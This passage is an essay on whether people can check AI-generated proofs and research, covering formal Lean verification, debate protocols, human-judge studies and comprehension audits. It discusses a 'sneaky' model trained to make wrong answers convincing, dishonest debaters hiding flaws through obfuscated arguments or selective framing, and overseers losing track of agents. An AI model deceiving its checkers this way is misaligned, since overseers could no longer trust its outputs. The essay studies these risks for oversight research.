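If recoding takes this much skilled work, people need a reason to do it. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove a result and more for digesting the proof by explaining it, refereeing it, and eventually working it into textbooks in its most natural form. In the past, whoever found a proof had usually understood it, so mathematicians didn't have to choose which to reward. With AI, people can get a proof without understanding it, and Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that authors who can't give a clear expert talk on a result shouldn't publish it, even if a computer has checked every step.

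Tao also warns that a text can be easy to read but hard to learn from. AI-written proofs tend to explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. Even a polished proof may present hard and routine steps equally smoothly, which removes the signs of struggle that show a reader where to slow down.

In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof came with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), nobody had publicly said they had read all the text. Gamburd thinks people presumably still could, but he fears that later proofs will be so long and tangled that no one could fathom them in a lifetime. He expects this because the main reward in training is the proof checker's verdict, and the checker doesn't test whether anyone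 can follow the argument.

The incentive is real, but the size of this proof is weaker evidence than it seems. Reading the Lean code at one line a minute, eight hours a day, would take about three and a half years, but nobody would choose to learn the proof that way. Gamburd himself reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the same problem with machine assistance, explained the main ideas of that work to Tao in a half-hour phone call. The two proofs are different, but both build on a programme that people had started, so there is some reason to hope that OpenAI's can be explained briefly too.

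Developers can also reward models for legibility. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found that training a model only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder for people to check. They then trained the model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and trained a "sneaky" version to write wrong solutions that the smaller model would accept. As training went on, people working under time pressure became better at judging the honest model's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky model's. The honest model also lost some accuracy. Rewarding legibility can therefore work on easy problems, but the same training can teach a model to make mistakes look convincing. It also doesn't directly reward understanding, since a reader can confirm each line of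 a solution and still miss the idea, as with Tao's polished proofs.

People may also want to understand the computation that leads to an AI's answers, which has proved harder than understanding its theorems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to get, but translating some of its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Lindsey writes that tools for this translation are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, people get a partial summary of the model in words and can't be sure what it leaves out.

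## Whether people can check what they do not understand

According to P4, a person can check a result only by understanding it. In November 2026 mathematicians had to check a result that nobody understood. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 is about where a certain function equals zero, which bears on how regularly the prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November without a paper in English. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, and that Alpöge's earlier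 figure of over 250,000 was a joke.

### Certified in a day

The next day, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of definitions and theorems, declared full confidence in the proof. Their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), lists four criteria and explains how the proof met each of them:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
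2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same raw proof file.
3. The code proves the right statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the raw file. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The raw file is inert, so malicious code hidden in the original library could not have interfered.

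None of this required anyone to know why the hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." So P4 is false for formal mathematics.

In an earlier, smaller case, a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check a proof by Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who had lingering doubts about it. According to Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

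A proof that people can read isn't necessarily easier to trust. At about the same time as Alpöge, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page proof, written without AI, of the hypothesis. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole argument turned out to depend on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

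Understanding of Alpöge's proof has begun to catch up. By 30 November, according to McBurnett, a group at Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein had directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page exposition and followed it with a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola had produced a 73-page account that states which steps it still takes on trust. The company Axiom had extended the method to related hypotheses, assuming three published theorems. But so much of this work involved AI that it is hard to tell how much people themselves understand. Mathematicians do want to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne's talk.

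In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should be intelligible, something mathematicians can share and learn from. They argue that readers of such a proof don't have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because in principle each of them can check the proof alone. Anyone with a computer can also rerun the checkers on Alpöge's proof, so believing it isn't quite like taking a stranger's word, but that person still learns only that the theorem is true. Buzzard made a similar complaint about a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Claude agents wrote in eleven days. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he compiled the code and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

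These are good reasons to want more than a certificate, and they fit Tao's argument for rewarding digestion. But they don't support P4, which is only about checking.

### What somebody still has to read

No program can settle the first of the four criteria. A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement means what mathematicians intended. Kallel and El Louadi point out that to compare the formal statement with the informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to judge whether that version was faithful.

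One of their examples comes from the project that formally proved the Kepler conjecture, about how densely equal spheres can fill space. Inside a ball of radius r, the density of any packing should be at most π/√18 + c/r, with a single constant c for all packings. In 2017 a reader noticed that the argument had let c depend on the packing. The mistake did little harm, because for any one packing the bound still approaches π/√18 as r grows. But the two versions are different theorems, and a checker would accept a correct proof of either.

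For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib's contributors had already done this work. OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten results in mathematics and computer science, all with complete Lean proofs, was harder to judge. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files and found 20.6 megabytes of proof but only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, so a human reader needs to read only the statements, about a quarter of one percent of the total. However, the statements introduce 218 new definitions, often where Mathlib's could have been used, and the reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term. According to OpenAI's records, AI agents did the review, though a person may have read the statements without recording it.

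The statement that caused the most trouble, which concerns a conjecture by Alain Connes about algebras built from groups, is 223 lines long and has 22 local definitions. Kallel and El Louadi think reading it would take an afternoon, but certifying it would take days and require a specialist in these algebras who also reads Lean fluently. Four weeks after the release, mathematicians were still arguing about the result.

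I&nbsp;

That argument centres on the infinite conjugacy class (ICC) condition, which a critic claimed OpenAI's groups fail to meet. But by Kallel and El Louadi's own account, the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, Lean has confirmed that the groups meet it, and a reader only has to read the other definitions. The episode is therefore weaker evidence of a gap in formal checking than Kallel and El Louadi suggest, though it shows how long a dispute can last when no qualified reader steps in.

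People can check a formal proof without knowing why it works, as long as somebody understands what it proves. That is much less than P4 requires, and it is easier with limited working memory because a reader can take the definitions one at a time.

### Checking one step in a trillion

Most work has no proof checker. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is an attempt to make such work checkable too. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. Suppose that the answer depends on a computation of 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and that each step combines two bits into one by a simple rule, such as "1 only if both inputs are 1". The debaters, Alice and Bob, then use a method called cross-examination:

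1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with the answer.
2. Bob either accepts this record or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the address of that step, which takes 40 bits because there are 2⁴⁰ possible places, and then looks up three bits in Alice's record: the step's result and its two inputs.
4. The judge applies the rule. If the result is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

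This works because a computation in which every step follows from its inputs must end in the right answer, so a wrong answer means there is at least one bad step for Bob to find, while a correct record contains none. The judge reads 43 bits, which takes about four seconds at 10 bits per second. Reading the whole record would take about 3,500 years. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one bit to what the judge reads. The judge has to relate only three values and a rule, which fits within four chunks. Yampolskiy's comparison of people with weak automata leaves out this kind of help from an opponent.

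The theorem assumes that any mistake sits in some particular step. This is true of a computation, but advice can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. The theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the amount of work stays this low for more realistic debaters. Finally, the judge has to decide the small question correctly, which is trivial for a rule about two bits but harder for a point of contract law. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

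### When nobody can find the flaw

Writing out every step is rarely practical, so in many versions of debate the debaters split a claim into smaller claims and pursue only one of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value, then narrows the objection to a single call to a library. Finally, it claims that the installed version of the library differs from its documentation, so the judge only has to look up the version.

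A dishonest debater can break an easy question into claims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even if both debaters know that one exists. This problem, called obfuscated arguments, appeared in debate experiments as early as 2020.

In the proposed repair, Alice still splits the claim, but Bob now only gives a probability for each part. Alice then has to choose a part where Bob's estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither side can locate a flaw, Bob wins, so Alice gains nothing by hiding one. Bob also needs only about as much computing power as Alice.

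The drawback is that Alice can lose even when her claim is true. The guarantee for honest arguments covers only stable ones, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. For example, if an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all hold, its conclusion is about 90 percent likely when each step has a probability of 99.99 percent, but only 37 percent likely when each has a probability of 99.9 percent. Long proofs have this structure, but they have their own checkers. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version.

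### Trials with human judges

These theorems describe ideal judges, and real judges have done worse. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people judged answers from a model they knew was usually right. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, medicine or Lojban (a constructed language).

In one study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after questioning an AI model that had answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55 to 71 percent, but they would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both sides, as in a one-round debate. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the model was wrong.

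People in the other study had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. All saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and half also got a list of points to research that GPT-4 had written. Those with the list scored 73 percent, compared with 74 percent for those without it. After their research, people were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, which Recchia and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Ten others who worked without AI also averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study.

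In an earlier, more encouraging trial, people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and suspect that people mostly answered for themselves when they knew the subject and deferred to the model when they didn't. This way of working together helps less as models answer more questions correctly on their own.

The two studies used models that are now old, and neither tested full cross-examination, in which an opponent narrows the dispute to one small point. They do show that when people have neither understanding nor a reliable procedure, their checking works no better than simple trust. Outside formal mathematics, P4 is therefore closer to the truth, at least until someone shows that such a procedure works with human judges.

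### More output than anyone can read

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI-written code could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for experts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

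They also measured code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent, while human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. Cleaner or more repetitive code could partly explain the decline, and the AI laboratories' own projects may differ from these. But the decline is large, and it fits what the laboratories' staff describe.

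Overseeing an AI agent while it works is harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the overseer has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions, and that current interfaces do little to support this load on working memory. Unlike a Lean file, an agent's activity keeps changing while someone reads it, so the overseer is more like a person taking a memory test. People who get repeated approval requests also stop paying attention to what they approve. As they get less practice at the work, they gradually lose the skill to judge it.

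Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits as a remedy. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it for up to about ninety minutes. Those people would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without AI producing their answers. No one person would have to know everything, as long as someone in the group understood each important aspect. If the group failed, development of that work and any release that depends on it would stop until they had filled the gap in their understanding.

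Auditors could examine a random sample of contributions instead of all of them. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, and groups might cram for the meeting. Dividing the knowledge among several people means that no one has to remember all of it, but a group could then pass without anyone seeing how the parts fit together. The audits would not require staff to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field as a whole understands.
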